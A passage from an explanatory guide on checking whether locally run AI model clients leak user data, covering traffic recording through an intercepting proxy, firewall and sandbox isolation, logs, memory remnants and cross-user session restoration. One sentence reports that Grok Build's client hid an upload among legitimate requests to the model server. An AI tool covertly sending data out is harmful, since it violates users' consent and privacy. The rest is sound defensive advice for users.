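The user should therefore reconnect and record the client's traffic with an intercepting proxy that is the client's only route out. This works better with a local model than with a hosted one. With a hosted model, an upload can hide among legitimate requests to the model server, as Grok Build's did. A local model needs no such requests, so the user can ask for an explanation of every outgoing connection, including encrypted ones. Traffic between programs on the same computer doesn't count. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of consumer software for running models, treats it as expected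 and tests only for connections that leave the machine.

A user can block the client from the internet with a firewall rule or run it in a sandbox without a network connection. Unlike a recording of network traffic, either measure also covers later updates, as long as it stays in place. The user then has to download models and updates separately, and the agent can't search the web.

Data that stays on the computer can still reach other people. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* examined the software's default logging and searched the computer's memory for text left over after a session had ended. Anyone with access to the computer or its backups could read a log that contains prompts. In an office that shares one model server, the software can also save one person's session and load it later, possibly for someone else. The study tested for this by planting a unique secret in one user's session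 and trying to restore that session from another user's account. Any office can repeat the test before it lets staff use the server for confidential work.
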